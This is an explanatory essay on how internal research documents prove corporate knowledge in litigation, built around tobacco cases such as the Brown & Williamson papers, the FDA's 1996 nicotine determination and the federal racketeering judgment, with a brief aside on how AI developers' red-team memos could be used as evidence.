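# Internal company research as proof of corporate knowledge in tobacco, social media and AI cases

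## What has to be shown to prove that a company knew

An internal research document is a study, slide deck, memo or message that people inside a company write about its product's effects and do not mean to publish. In American lawsuits over cigarettes and social media, such documents are now some of the main evidence that a company knew about harms it denied or played down in public. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2009), upheld a fraud judgment against the large cigarette companies largely on evidence that their executives had publicly contradicted the companies' own research. Developers of AI models now write similar documents, and a dispute over what a developer knew may one day depend on them.

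These disputes raise three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the harm was real, whether the company knew of it, and whether the company misled anyone about it. Answering yes to one does not mean the answer to the others is yes. For example, a company may know of a harm and warn everyone about it, or deny in good faith a harm that later turns out to be real.

### One memo and five things it might prove

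Suppose a company sells a plug-in air freshener in a box marked "safe for nurseries". In March one of its chemists writes to the vice president for product safety:

> Children coughed at night about twice as often in the twenty homes with the device as in the twenty without. This fits what we saw last year. Nobody has run the larger test I asked for in January. Marketing wants to keep "safe for nurseries" on the box until the spring orders are in.

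A lawyer suing the company could try to prove five things with this memo: that the harm exists, that the company had notice of the harm, that it knew about the harm, that it was reckless, and that it intended to deceive.

The memo is weak evidence of harm. Forty homes is a small sample, and the families with the device may also have had damper houses. A court would want outside studies and expert witnesses. If those show that the air freshener is harmless, memos in which employees worried about it would not prove otherwise.

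Notice means having received a warning that a harm may exist. The chemist's memo is close to conclusive proof of notice, provided the vice president received it. It counts as a warning even if the chemist turned out to be wrong.

To prove knowledge, a lawyer must also show that someone at the company believed the warning and that the warning was true. The sentence about last year suggests that the chemist believed it, but it doesn't show whether the vice president did. A one-line reply from the vice president ("agreed, same as last time") might help the lawyer more than the memo. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that knowledge under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the federal government, depends on what the defendant actually believed, not on what an objectively reasonable person might have known or believed. A company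 therefore gains little from a plausible excuse that nobody there believed at the time, and its internal messages are the obvious place to check.

Reckless disregard means making a statement without caring whether it is true. The missing larger test suggests reckless disregard, because the company kept printing boxes while nobody followed up the warning. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. In another case under the False Claims Act, the D.C. Circuit (2010) equated reckless disregard with "aggravated gross negligence" and said the statute does not cover honest mistakes or mere negligence.

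Fraud also requires specific intent, the purpose to deceive, which a court must normally trace to particular people. The memo's last sentence, which a plaintiff's lawyer would read aloud to a jury, is only a chemist's account of what some unnamed colleagues want. The lawyer would still have to find out who approved the box and what that person believed about the coughing. Confessions are rare, so courts allow juries and judges to infer intent from the circumstances, as the D.C. Circuit did with the cigarette executives. The lawyer also needs the box itself, because the memo alone cannot show that the company misled anybody.

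The claim determines how many of the five a plaintiff must prove. A claim that the company carelessly failed to warn parents requires proof of real harm and, roughly, notice. A fraud claim requires proof of a false or misleading statement and the intent behind it.

### How a company can know anything

Corporate knowledge is what the law treats a company as knowing. Because a company has no mind, judges work this out from what its employees and officers knew. They usually rely on a doctrine called *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), which makes a company legally responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) explains that prosecutors in a criminal case must therefore prove that at least one employee had the guilty state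 of mind.

That works badly when knowledge is scattered among employees. Nyquist and her co-authors, who practise at the law firm Covington & Burling and write with corporate defendants in mind, give an example. Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Employee B knows of a conflict but doesn't know about the certificate. The company has made a false statement without any employee knowing it was false.

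The theory of collective knowledge is meant to close this gap. Under this theory, a company knows the sum of what its employees know, even if no single person knew it all. Its best-known statement is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within fifteen days. On thirty-one occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough cashed between two and four checks with a single teller at one branch. Each check was for less than $10,000, but he received more than $10,000 in cash each time. Only in May 1985, soon after a grand jury had sent it a subpoena, did the bank report these withdrawals.

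The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew "the totality of what all of the employees know" from doing their jobs. He said that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second another part and a third the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank's lawyers objected that this invited jurors to convict it for having a poor internal communications network. The appeal judges disagreed. They reasoned that large companies divide up their work, and that a company should not be able to plead innocence because no one employee had put all the information together.

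Willfulness was a separate element. The jury could find it if an employee had willfully failed to file or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. Much of the proof came from the bank's own documents. In a May 1983 memo, the bank had told all branch managers and head tellers to report multiple transactions that added up to more than $10,000 in a day. A teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew McDonough's withdrawals had to be reported and once chose not to file because he was "a good customer". Staff guessed that McDonough was a bookie. After an internal investigation, someone at the bank wrote that whoever managed the branch "would have to have known that something strange was going on".

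Lawyers still argue over what the case stands for. Nyquist and colleagues read it as an ordinary case after all, because the appeal judges could point to one head teller who knew and acted willfully. But the same jury acquitted Murphy and another head teller of aiding the failure to file, so it may have convicted the bank for its indifference instead. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* discusses a 1997 article by Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein, who take the case to require willful blindness, meaning that the company had avoided finding out.

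The objection to collective knowledge is that it treats poor communication within a company as guilt. Under the broad version, a company could be convicted of filing false returns because the one employee who knew they were false was out sick that day. The D.C. Circuit took this objection seriously in a 2010 decision. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) had promised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advice free of conflicts of interest while doing business with firms that had a stake in the same subject. The trial judge told jurors to combine everything that every employee knew into one "collective pool", and they found for the government, which stood to collect about $6.5 million in tripled damages and penalties. The appeal judges threw out that part of the judgment. They wrote, quoting another court, that pooling lets a plaintiff build guilty knowledge from "scraps of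 'innocent' knowledge" held by people who may never have spoken to each other.

In the SAIC case, the appeals court said that if a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, a plaintiff may use that to show deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. The court also thought the jury could have found against SAIC based on what individual employees knew, but it could not tell whether the jury had done so.

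The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis thinks that both camps have misdescribed the theory. In *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, he imagines two tellers at different branches who each pay $5,500 to the same customer, and a third employee who knows that the bank must report payments over $10,000. Pooling what the three know doesn't establish that the bank had to file a report, because somebody would still have to connect the payments and add them up. Taken strictly, then, collective knowledge proves little. If courts also credit the company with whatever follows from the pooled facts, there is no obvious limit, since an infinite number of things follow. Diamantis would set the limit by asking what it would have cost the company to run a system that made the connection, and how common such systems are among its peers. That seems the most sensible proposal, although it makes "knowledge"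 look much like a duty to keep adequate records.

For now the theory is losing support, at least in criminal cases. Nyquist and colleagues find that courts disagree on whether to combine what different employees knew, and are generally unwilling to combine their intent. When prosecutors charged the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, a judge let the indictment stand in 2015 although the grand jury had been told it could consider the actions of all employees together. But the trial jurors were told they could find that the company acted willfully only if a particular employee had. In December 2025 senior Justice Department officials said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge an individual. Lawyers therefore want to know who wrote a document, who opened it, and whether any of those people later spoke for the company in public.

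### Getting the papers into court

Internal documents come out in four main ways. Someone may leak them to a reporter, or a whistleblower, usually a current or former employee, may take them to a regulator or legislature. An agency or grand jury may demand them. In a lawsuit, each side must give the other its relevant documents during discovery. The route affects what is missing, because a leaker or whistleblower chooses which documents to take. Discovery usually produces far more, and the plaintiff's lawyers then select from them.

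Once a document is out, a judge has to decide whether the jury may see it. The obvious obstacle is hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts, which American courts normally exclude. But under Rule 801 of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, an employee's statement is not hearsay when the other side offers it against the employer, as long as it concerns a matter within the employee's job and dates from the time of employment. Courts used to apply a stricter test, asking whether the company had authorised the employee to make the statement. Few employers hire people to make damaging statements, according to the drafters' notes in the U.S. Code (2013), and the drafters wanted courts to stop losing that evidence.

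The rule admitting an opposing party's statements is based on fairness between opponents, not on a belief that the statements are reliable. vLex's *§ 32.05 Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents* explains that a party has no need to cross-examine itself. The Eighth Circuit held that an employee who makes such a statement need not have first-hand knowledge of the facts in *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center, Inc.* (1978), a case about a wolf that an employee kept at his home. A jury may therefore see a memo that is wrong, and the company must then explain the error.

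An employee's remarks can generally be used against the company only if they concern the employee's job. vLex's *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions* gives the example of a truck driver whose remarks about his own accident are admissible but whose remarks about a securities investigation are not. By that logic, a judge might admit the air-freshener chemist's coughing figures but exclude the sentence about marketing. The party offering a document must also produce enough evidence that it is genuine, which can be difficult with leaked documents.

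The hearsay rule does not apply when a lawyer offers the memo only to prove notice, because the lawyer is using it to show that the vice president received a warning, whether or not the warning was accurate.

The rule works only against the party whose employee made the statement, which matters for complaints of selective quotation. A company that wants to show the jury its own reassuring memos needs another basis for admitting them, such as the exception for routine business records, which has several conditions. Rule 106 provides some help. The Federal Judicial Center's *Case Law Divergence from the Federal Rules of Evidence* says that under this rule, when one side introduces a document, the other may insist that the jury see at the same time any other part of it, or any other writing, that fairness requires.

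After a court admits a document as evidence, the judge or jury must still decide how much it proves. In most civil cases, the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely than not true, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. Criminal prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The "clear and convincing" evidence standard falls between the two. The U.S. Supreme Court required it in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) before a state could commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely, and many states require it before a jury may award punitive damages. The same memo can be enough to meet one of these standards but not another, so a civil verdict that a company knew of a harm does not mean that a prosecutor could have won.

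### The six standard replies

Companies confronted with their own documents tend to give the same answers:

- The documents are cherry-picked: the other side quotes those that support its claim and leaves out those that weaken it.
- The document is speculative or a draft: the author was thinking aloud, or had not finished.
- It is one employee's view and never became the company's.
- The study is too small or too weak to support what people now read into it.
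- The information was already public, so the company hid nothing.
- The document is privileged: it contains confidential legal advice, which attorney-client privilege keeps out of evidence (unless the client used the advice to further a crime or fraud).

Some of these defenses work against one charge but not another. The weakness of a study seriously undermines the claim that a harm is real but barely affects the claim that the company had notice. A company that argues the information was "already public" may be conceding that it knew in order to deny that it deceived anyone. The strength of the "one employee" defense depends on who the employee was. SAIC's lawyers called it "manifestly absurd" to infer recklessness from a single employee's membership in a trade association. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the employee was a vice president who sat on the association's board and campaigned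 on its behalf on the same subject as the government contract.

A body judging whether an AI developer had crossed an agreed limit would hear the same replies. Many developers publish a safety framework, which states the risks they test for and what they will do at each threshold. Evidence of a breach might be in a red-team memo, written by people whose task was to make the model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities, or in a draft evaluation, an unfinished test report on what the model can do. The developer could answer that the evaluation was only a draft, that the memo gave one tester's opinion after a few dozen attempts, and that it had already mentioned the problem in the system card, the document published with the model. If the body were not a court, the parties would have to agree beforehand on what evidence it could see and how sure it had to be.

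## The Brown and Williamson papers and the FDA's 1996 finding on nicotine

Brown & Williamson's internal research reached the public in 1994 because a paralegal had copied it. The company was then the third-largest cigarette maker in the United States and a subsidiary of British-American Tobacco (BATCO). In 1996, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied partly on those papers in *Nicotine in Cigarettes and Smokeless Tobacco Is a Drug* to decide what cigarette makers intended nicotine to do. The companies objected in writing and the agency replied point by point, so readers can compare many of the standard defenses with the agency's answers.

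### How the papers got out

Wyatt, Tarrant & Combs, a large Kentucky law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, hired Merrell Williams as a paralegal in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013). His job was to go through boxes of company records and mark the sensitive ones for review. He secretly copied several thousand pages.

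On 12 May 1994, a box of about 4,000 pages arrived at the office of Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, well known for his anti-smoking research. Glantz recalled in *Stubbing out the truth* (1996) that the only return address was "Mr Butts", apparently after the Doonesbury comic strip character. Reporters and members of Congress had been receiving company papers for some weeks. Brown & Williamson suspected Williams of leaking them and obtained a court order requiring him to testify under oath in Louisville. He did not appear, and the company's lawyers were still looking for him shortly before congressional hearings on the papers opened, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Lawyers Try to Smoke Out Possible Mole* (1994).

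The company called the papers stolen, as PBS reported, and went to court to get them back. It also litigated against Williams, whose lawyers included Alan Morrison of the Public Citizen Litigation Group, whose case files the Online Archive of California describes. The University of California nevertheless made the papers public. On 19 July 1995 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) began a series of articles about them, and in 1996 the University of California Press published the book *The Cigarette Papers*, which quotes them at length.

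Williams had picked out pages that he thought showed the company hiding what it knew, so the collection was not a representative sample of its files. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), the opening article in JAMA, drew on all the material its authors could get, including papers from Congress and from a former BATCO officer. This avoided a second round of selection, but the pages from Williams still reflected his choices.

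### Yeaman's memo and the executives' testimony

One of the papers is a memo of 17 July 1963 by Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel. He had been reading research that BATCO had commissioned from the Battelle Memorial Institute in Geneva under the name Project HIPPO. The Battelle scientists compared nicotine with the new tranquilizers, which BATCO feared might take customers away from tobacco. They reported that nicotine helped the body respond to stress and regulated weight. A companion paper contained a theory of how smokers become addicted. BATCO's science adviser, Charles Ellis, sent that paper to Yeaman, who wrote his memo less than three weeks later. Yeaman wrote that nicotine is addictive and concluded, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

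In April 1994 the chief executives of the seven largest tobacco companies told Congress under oath that cigarettes were not addictive. Less than a month later, the box of Brown and Williamson papers reached San Francisco, according to an encyclopedia entry titled *Documents*.

The contrast badly damaged the industry, but the memo proves less about the testimony than it seems to. It is excellent evidence that a senior officer of Brown & Williamson believed in 1963 that nicotine was addictive. It adds little to the proof that he was right, because Yeaman was a lawyer summarizing other people's science. It also doesn't show what seven other people, only one of whom ran Yeaman's company, believed thirty-one years later. Proving that any of them lied would require evidence of what that person had read or said.

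The word "addiction" was also open to dispute. In a 1962 speech, Ellis had called smoking "a habit of addiction", but in 1964 the U.S. Surgeon General classed it as a habit and not an addiction. Brown & Williamson claimed that the Surgeon General's view overrode Ellis's. The FDA found this argument baffling, and it is baffling as an account of what Ellis believed in 1962. The argument is stronger as a reason for caution about the word itself, though it was weaker by 1994, because the FDA dated the scientific consensus that nicotine is addictive to the years after 1980.

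Asked that same year whether tobacco was addictive, F. Ross Johnson, a former chief executive of R. J. Reynolds, said, "Of course it's addictive. That's why you smoke the stuff." Reynolds replied that Johnson had not meant the word in its technical sense and had already left the company.

Besides alleging theft, Brown & Williamson said that Yeaman's memo was privileged, a claim that was part of the wider dispute over lawyers' control of tobacco research. The FDA replied that the memo was no longer confidential because newspapers and a university had published it. The company called the Battelle paper on addiction "nothing more than speculation" and pointed out that its own employees had not written it. The agency conceded that the paper's account of the mechanism was guesswork but observed that the paper took the addiction itself for granted. The company also said that Project HIPPO had failed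 to confirm its hypotheses. This was partly true, since the Battelle scientists had not shown that nicotine worked through the particular biochemical routes they proposed, but they did report its effects on stress and weight.

The complaint about theft, whatever its merits, did not dispute a word of what Yeaman had written.

### What the FDA had to decide

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the FDA power over drugs and medical devices, and its definitions of both include products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Cigarette makers did not advertise nicotine as a drug, so the agency had to find other evidence of their intent.

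The FDA began with the dictionary, where "intend" can mean either to have a use in mind or to design a thing for that use. Its regulations also required it to look for "objective intent", which it could infer from circumstances such as a maker's knowledge that customers use the product for a purpose it doesn't advertise. This standard is much broader than the specific intent that fraud requires. A company could publish everything it knew about nicotine, deceive nobody and still intend its cigarettes to act on the body in the agency's sense. The FDA counted articles that Reynolds scientists had published in journals as evidence against Reynolds.

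Company papers supplied one of three independent grounds for the FDA's finding. The other two were that any reasonable manufacturer would foresee nicotine's effects and that people did smoke to get them. The FDA published its first analysis in August 1995, received the companies' main comments in January 1996 and issued its final determination in August 1996. The same agency therefore made the case, considered the companies' response and decided the outcome, without cross-examination. It described its task as reaching the best factual judgments it could from the record, which is vaguer than the standards of proof that courts apply.

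The FDA's record was incomplete because the manufacturers had not supplied the papers it requested in July 1994 on nicotine's effects and its role in cigarette design. The company material it did have came from leaks, lawsuits, former employees, public comments and the *Congressional Record*, where a large batch of Philip Morris papers appeared in July 1995.

### Project Table

Project Table was a Philip Morris proposal for a product that would heat tobacco instead of burning it. A draft report on the project, which the FDA dated to around 1992, described the product as "a nicotine delivery device". It stated that people smoke for different reasons, but "the primary reason is to deliver nicotine into their bodies". It grouped cigarettes with nicotine patches, inhalers and chewing gum, and explained how nicotine travels from the lungs to the brain in about eight to ten seconds.

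The draft became news in December 1995, when the *Wall Street Journal* obtained it. The Roanoke Times ran an Associated Press story under the headline *Document Links Nicotine, Cocaine* (1995). The draft named cocaine as a similar organic chemical, along with morphine, atropine and quinine, which is best known as a treatment for malaria. The comparison concerned a family of nitrogen-containing substances that act on the body. The headline was accurate, but people who read only the headline would have got a rather different impression from the one the draft gave.

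Philip Morris objected to how the agency had read its papers in general, but the agency's replies mention no objection to this draft in particular. The company argued that its scientists were unsure why people smoke and had studied other motives too, that the agency had left out passages that changed the meaning, and that many of the statements were only hypotheses.

The agency's best answer to the point about uncertainty came from William Dunn, a senior Philip Morris scientist. In 1972 Dunn wrote of his "conviction" that the product was nicotine and the cigarette merely its package. He was unsure about a different question, writing that even if smokers seek nicotine, nobody had yet explained why they want it. Similarly, Helmut Wakeham, the head of research, began a 1969 speech to the Philip Morris board by saying that scientists could not yet give a definitive explanation of smoking, but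 ended with his department's conviction that the explanation lay in the drug effects of smoke. A company lawyer could accurately quote the opening, and a regulator the ending.

It is harder to judge whether the FDA was fair to omit certain passages. The agency left out a paragraph that Dunn had added after describing the cigarette as a dispenser of nicotine. To reassure anyone whom this "drug-like conceptualization" might alarm, he wrote that wine dispenses alcohol, coffee dispenses caffeine and matches dispense heat. The paragraph softens the tone but does not change what Dunn thought a cigarette delivered. In another paper, Philip Morris researchers wondered whether hyperactive children might later take up smoking because nicotine calmed them. The agency omitted several sentences, including "Needless to say, we will not propose giving cigarettes to children." The FDA replied that the full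 passage was consistent with its finding, which was correct because the researchers plainly regarded nicotine as a stimulant drug. But the omission could still be unfair to the company, because a reader judging its conduct toward children would have wanted that sentence.

The FDA cited the Table draft mainly as more recent evidence that Philip Morris's views on nicotine had not changed. Most of the FDA's Philip Morris papers dated from the early 1980s or before, and the two former company scientists whose statements it relied on, William Farone and Ian Uydess, had left in 1984 and 1989. The draft was an unfinished report, and the FDA named no author for it. It is good evidence that somebody at Philip Morris still regarded nicotine as a drug in about 1992, but the draft alone could not support the FDA's claim that Philip Morris "officials" continued to do so.

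### The Teague memoranda

In a nine-page planning memorandum written in April 1972, Claude Teague, assistant director of research at R. J. Reynolds, called nicotine a potent and habit-forming drug and described the tobacco industry as a "specialized, highly ritualized and stylized segment of the pharmaceutical industry". He argued that confirmed smokers mainly want the physical satisfaction of nicotine, so the company should design its products around the dose. He proposed reducing the tar for each unit of nicotine in the short run, and imagined eventually providing pure nicotine in some attractive form without tar.

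In February 1973 he wrote a second memorandum, about new brands for what he called the youth market. In it, he argued that beginners, whom he called "pre-smokers" and "learners", do not yet want the effects of nicotine and may find them unpleasant. He therefore proposed a cigarette with 1.0 to 1.3 milligrams of nicotine, the least that confirmed smokers would accept, and with smoke chemistry that would slow its absorption.

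Reynolds objected that Teague was only offering a hypothesis to stimulate discussion. The company stressed a paragraph that begins with an "if", supposing that nicotine is the essential element of tobacco products, along with other phrases that suggested doubt, and called his suppositions "very tentative". For its first analysis, the FDA had seen only two paragraphs of the memorandum, printed in the *New York Times*. It received the whole memorandum during the comment period and could then show that Teague had stated the supposition as fact several paragraphs before the "if", which it called a rhetorical device.

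The agency had the stronger argument. Teague wrote that nicotine's physiological actions were "still poorly understood", but, like Dunn, he was hedging about how nicotine works. He did not express similar doubt that confirmed smokers wanted it. The episode also shows that a complete document is more useful to either side than an extract, because Reynolds could make a respectable argument about two paragraphs but not about the full nine pages.

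Its other objection was that a company's "institutional intent" appears only in statements that the company has adopted "after whatever formalities required by the decision-making procedures of the institution". Under that test, almost no internal research document would count, since few companies formally vote on what they know. The agency replied that a corporation normally relies on its research department to tell it what a product does to people. It added that many of the statements came from executives, and quoted a court's remark that when a major executive speaks, everybody in the corporate hierarchy listens. At Philip Morris, it noted, the chief executive and the president met senior scientists every month. The agency offered no comparable record of meetings for Reynolds, where it relied on Teague's later promotion and his rank, which it once misstated as assistant vice president.

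Reynolds's later conduct is stronger evidence than Teague's title. In the late 1980s, the company briefly sold Premier, a device that looked like a cigarette but heated its nicotine instead of burning tobacco. Reynolds tested whether Premier put about as much nicotine into smokers' blood as an ordinary cigarette, even though it cut most other substances in the smoke by about 90 percent. If nicotine were there for flavor, the company would not have needed to measure it in the blood. Reynolds replied that it was only comparing two products, but it had not run a similar blood comparison for any other substance in the smoke.

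When smokers sued Reynolds over addiction, the company argued in a 1990 brief that they could not complain because the habit-forming properties of cigarettes had been common knowledge for most of the century. Reynolds later told the FDA that the brief referred only to widespread "allegations" of addiction. The FDA answered that Reynolds could not claim both that every smoker knew cigarettes were habit-forming and that the company itself did not know.

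### Project Wheat

The dispute over BATCO's Project Wheat, from the mid-1970s, was more technical because the project was a study with a design and results. Researchers first surveyed more than a thousand British male smokers and grouped them by their "inner need" to smoke. Men scored high if they smoked to relieve stress, concentrate, control their appetite or stop a craving. The men then tried experimental cigarettes containing different amounts of nicotine. The researchers wanted to know whether men with greater inner need preferred more nicotine, so that the company could design cigarettes for each group.

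The researchers reported in January 1976 that the high-need groups "tend to prefer relatively high nicotine cigarettes", as they had predicted. They also found a conflict between smokers' worry about health, which pushed them toward low-tar brands, and their inner need, which pulled them toward nicotine. From this they built a model of the market in which more than 40 percent of smokers wanted a cigarette with less tar and more nicotine than any then on sale.

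Brown & Williamson made four objections to the agency's use of the study:

- The agency had no basis for treating "inner need" as a need for nicotine's drug effects.
- The researchers had found no significant correlation between inner need and preferred nicotine.
- The term "inner need" came from an outside researcher.
- The agency had falsely suggested that the study identified an "addictive" dose.

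The FDA denied making the suggestion about an addictive dose. On the correlation, it quoted the researchers' conclusion that high-need groups preferred more nicotine. This does not fully answer the objection, because groups can "tend to prefer" something even when the statistical relationship is weak, and the agency gave no figure for its strength. A scientist who wanted to know whether inner need determines how much nicotine people like would have reason to side with the company, or at least to ask for the data.

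The FDA, however, wanted to know what BATCO thought it was selling. Brown & Williamson acknowledged that the study was meant to find out whether smokers with an inner need had preferred levels of nicotine, and that the company would use the answer in designing cigarettes. Those admissions would have been enough for the agency's point even if the experiment had failed completely.

The agency noted that BATCO's researchers had linked "inner need" to work by a scientist named Russell, who proposed ranking smokers on a single scale of "pharmacological addiction". It concluded that the researchers agreed with Russell that inner need was related to addiction. They had written that their suggestion of using one scale was very much in line with his, which supports the agency's reading, but more weakly than it claimed. Project HIPPO adds some support. It had reported to BATCO in 1963 that nicotine's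 main benefits were stress relief and weight control, both of which the Wheat researchers later included in inner need.

### Why the agency did not rely on single quotations

Each of these papers had a weakness that a good lawyer could find. The agency responded by citing hundreds of documents and stating in a footnote that no single one was essential to its conclusion. It added in the same footnote that it would have reached the same conclusion without anything it received after August 1995. The Table draft and the full Teague memoranda, two of its most quotable exhibits, arrived after that date, so by the agency's account they served as corroboration.

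The FDA's case rested first on the fact that scientists and executives at several companies had expressed much the same view of nicotine for three decades, in board presentations, conference minutes, research plans and product proposals. A single researcher's remark in 1972 could be dismissed as eccentric, but that explanation is less plausible for similar statements made at competing firms, in different years and for different readers. The companies argued that no one could infer from old statements what they intended with the cigarettes they were then selling. The agency replied that the cigarettes still delivered enough nicotine to cause addiction, and that the statements continued into the 1990s.

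Repeated remarks about nicotine are weaker evidence when someone chose the papers by looking for such remarks. The agency partly guarded against this by examining what the companies had chosen to study. William Campbell, then president of Philip Morris, had told Congress that to the extent the company controlled nicotine through blending, it did so for taste. If so, its laboratories should have put considerable effort into studying how nicotine tastes. A 1980 Philip Morris research plan described fifteen major studies, eleven of which examined nicotine's drug effects or how smokers regulate their dose. When asked for evidence that its scientists had taken other motives seriously, the company cited one document from 1970. Reynolds cited four studies on nicotine and taste, but it had carried out only one of them itself and had presented that one after the agency's investigation began.

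Counting all the studies in a complete research plan is a much better test than collecting striking sentences, because the count includes studies that don't support the finding. The FDA could apply this test only where it had such a plan, and it couldn't apply it to the companies' archives because the companies had declined to open them.

The FDA's second source of evidence was the design of the cigarettes. Engineers have to decide how much nicotine goes into a cigarette, whereas a memo may never have influenced anyone. The agency found that the brands advertised as lowest in tar and nicotine used the blends with the highest concentrations of nicotine. Brown & Williamson had bred a tobacco plant called Y-1 with about 6 percent nicotine by weight, roughly twice the usual level, and used it in five brands in 1993. The company said it had never used Y-1 in commercial cigarettes to raise the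 ratio of nicotine to tar, but it did not dispute that it had developed the plant for that purpose.

The companies said they designed cigarettes only to satisfy their customers. The FDA accepted this and used it against them, reasoning that if customers smoke for nicotine's effects, and the maker knows it, then satisfying customers means supplying those effects. I find no good reply to this in the companies' comments.

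The agency also based its finding on the manufacturers' failure to offer a convincing alternative explanation, even though they alone had all the files. This reasoning is partly fair, but companies facing lawsuits from smokers had other reasons to keep their files closed, so their silence falls short of an admission.

The FDA also left some evidence out. Jerome Rivers, a former supervisor at a Philip Morris plant, had given a declaration about reconstituted tobacco, a sheet material made partly from tobacco scraps. Philip Morris answered with affidavits from two current employees who denied some of what he said. The agency had no hearing at which to test any of these statements, and it relied on neither the declaration nor the affidavits. It kept the statements of Farone and Uydess, which Philip Morris also attacked, because company papers supported them. The agency still used the affidavits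 to answer Philip Morris's complaint that Farone had not backed every statement with a document, pointing out that they cited no documents either.

The FDA conceded a few errors. It had said that an article by Reynolds scientists reported craving in smokers, but the article did not clearly do so. It had also attributed to Reynolds a marketing report that came from Imperial Tobacco, BATCO's Canadian subsidiary. Either mistake might have been serious if the FDA's case had depended on one or two quotations.

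### What the Supreme Court left standing

The manufacturers challenged the FDA's authority in court and won. In March 2000, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* that Congress had not given the agency power over tobacco products as companies ordinarily sell them. The majority reasoned that if the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covered cigarettes, the FDA would have to ban them, because it had found them so dangerous. But Congress had passed a series of laws on cigarette labels and advertising that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale, so the majority concluded that the Act did not cover them.

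The Supreme Court did not review the FDA's factual findings, and no court had overturned them. The manufacturers had argued that a product is "intended" as a drug only if its maker advertises it as one, which would have made the internal papers irrelevant. The majority said it did not need to settle this, because the FDA would lose even if its broader reading of "intended" was correct. The justices also did not consider whether the agency, in interpreting the papers, had given enough weight to Teague's "if" or had overstated the results of Project Wheat.

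The dispute over nicotine soon became less important. In 2000 Philip Morris became the first major tobacco company to admit that nicotine is addictive (Elias, Hendlin and Ling 2018). Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over tobacco in 2009, so the agency no longer had to prove what manufacturers intended. The FDA had never needed to decide whether the companies had deceived smokers, which was the central question in the federal racketeering case that ended in a judgment against them in 2006.

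## The racketeering judgment against the American cigarette companies

In September 1999 the U.S. government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two of their trade organizations, alleging that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. The FDA had used papers from several of these companies to work out what they intended nicotine to do. To prove fraud, the government also had to show that the public statements were misleading and that the people who made or approved them meant to deceive.

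Gladys Kessler, a federal trial judge in Washington, heard the case. In 2000 she dismissed two counts that sought to recover some of the government's past medical spending, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. She let the other two go ahead under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a 1970 law that Congress aimed mainly at organized crime. RICO forbids anyone to run an "enterprise" through "a pattern of racketeering activity", which means at least two crimes from a long list that includes using the mail or the wires to carry out a fraud. Because this was a civil suit, nobody faced prison and the government did not have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

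In *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit explained that once there is a scheme to defraud, every letter or broadcast that furthers it counts as a racketeering act of this kind, even if it contains no lie. A private letter between two companies about paying for friendly research would therefore count. The government alleged 148 such acts. Kessler listed 108 as proved, 79 of them from the companies' admissions and stipulations. The companies mainly disputed the scheme itself, and above all whether anyone had knowingly lied.

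### The trial record

The companies wanted a jury, but Kessler refused in July 2002, according to the index of court orders in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v Philip Morris*. She therefore decided the facts herself and gave written reasons, which jurors do not do. A reader can look up a public denial in her opinion and see which internal papers she cited against it.

The trial opened in September 2004 and lasted nine months. Kessler heard 84 witnesses in person, received written testimony from 162 and admitted almost 14,000 exhibits. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes her as saying that before the trial the parties had exchanged millions of documents and she had issued more than 1,000 orders. Her opinion of 17 August 2006 contains 4,088 findings of fact. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *The RICO case turns 10 today* (2016) gives the opinion's length as 1,683 pages.

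The size of this record weakens the complaint that the documents were cherry-picked. Merrell Williams had chosen which Brown & Williamson papers to copy, and the FDA had worked without the companies' full files. In Kessler's court, the companies knew their own archives better than the government did and had nine months to respond to damaging documents with favorable ones.

The record still had gaps. In July 2004 Kessler found that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers "at the highest corporate level" had violated her order to preserve documents. She barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million, or $250,000 for each of them.

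### What Kessler found

In 1953 the presidents of five cigarette companies met to plan a response to growing public worry about smoking, and together hired a public relations firm. On 4 January 1954 the manufacturers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. In it they claimed that cigarettes did not injure health, that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer, and that scientists needed to do more research. The industry kept this position for more than forty years.

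In 1954, the companies had some basis for saying that the question was unsettled. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, accepted that scientists reached no consensus between 1953 and 1964, when the Surgeon General's report established one. The companies had much less basis for saying that cigarettes were harmless, because Kessler also found that people inside them recognized the growing evidence of harm before 1964.

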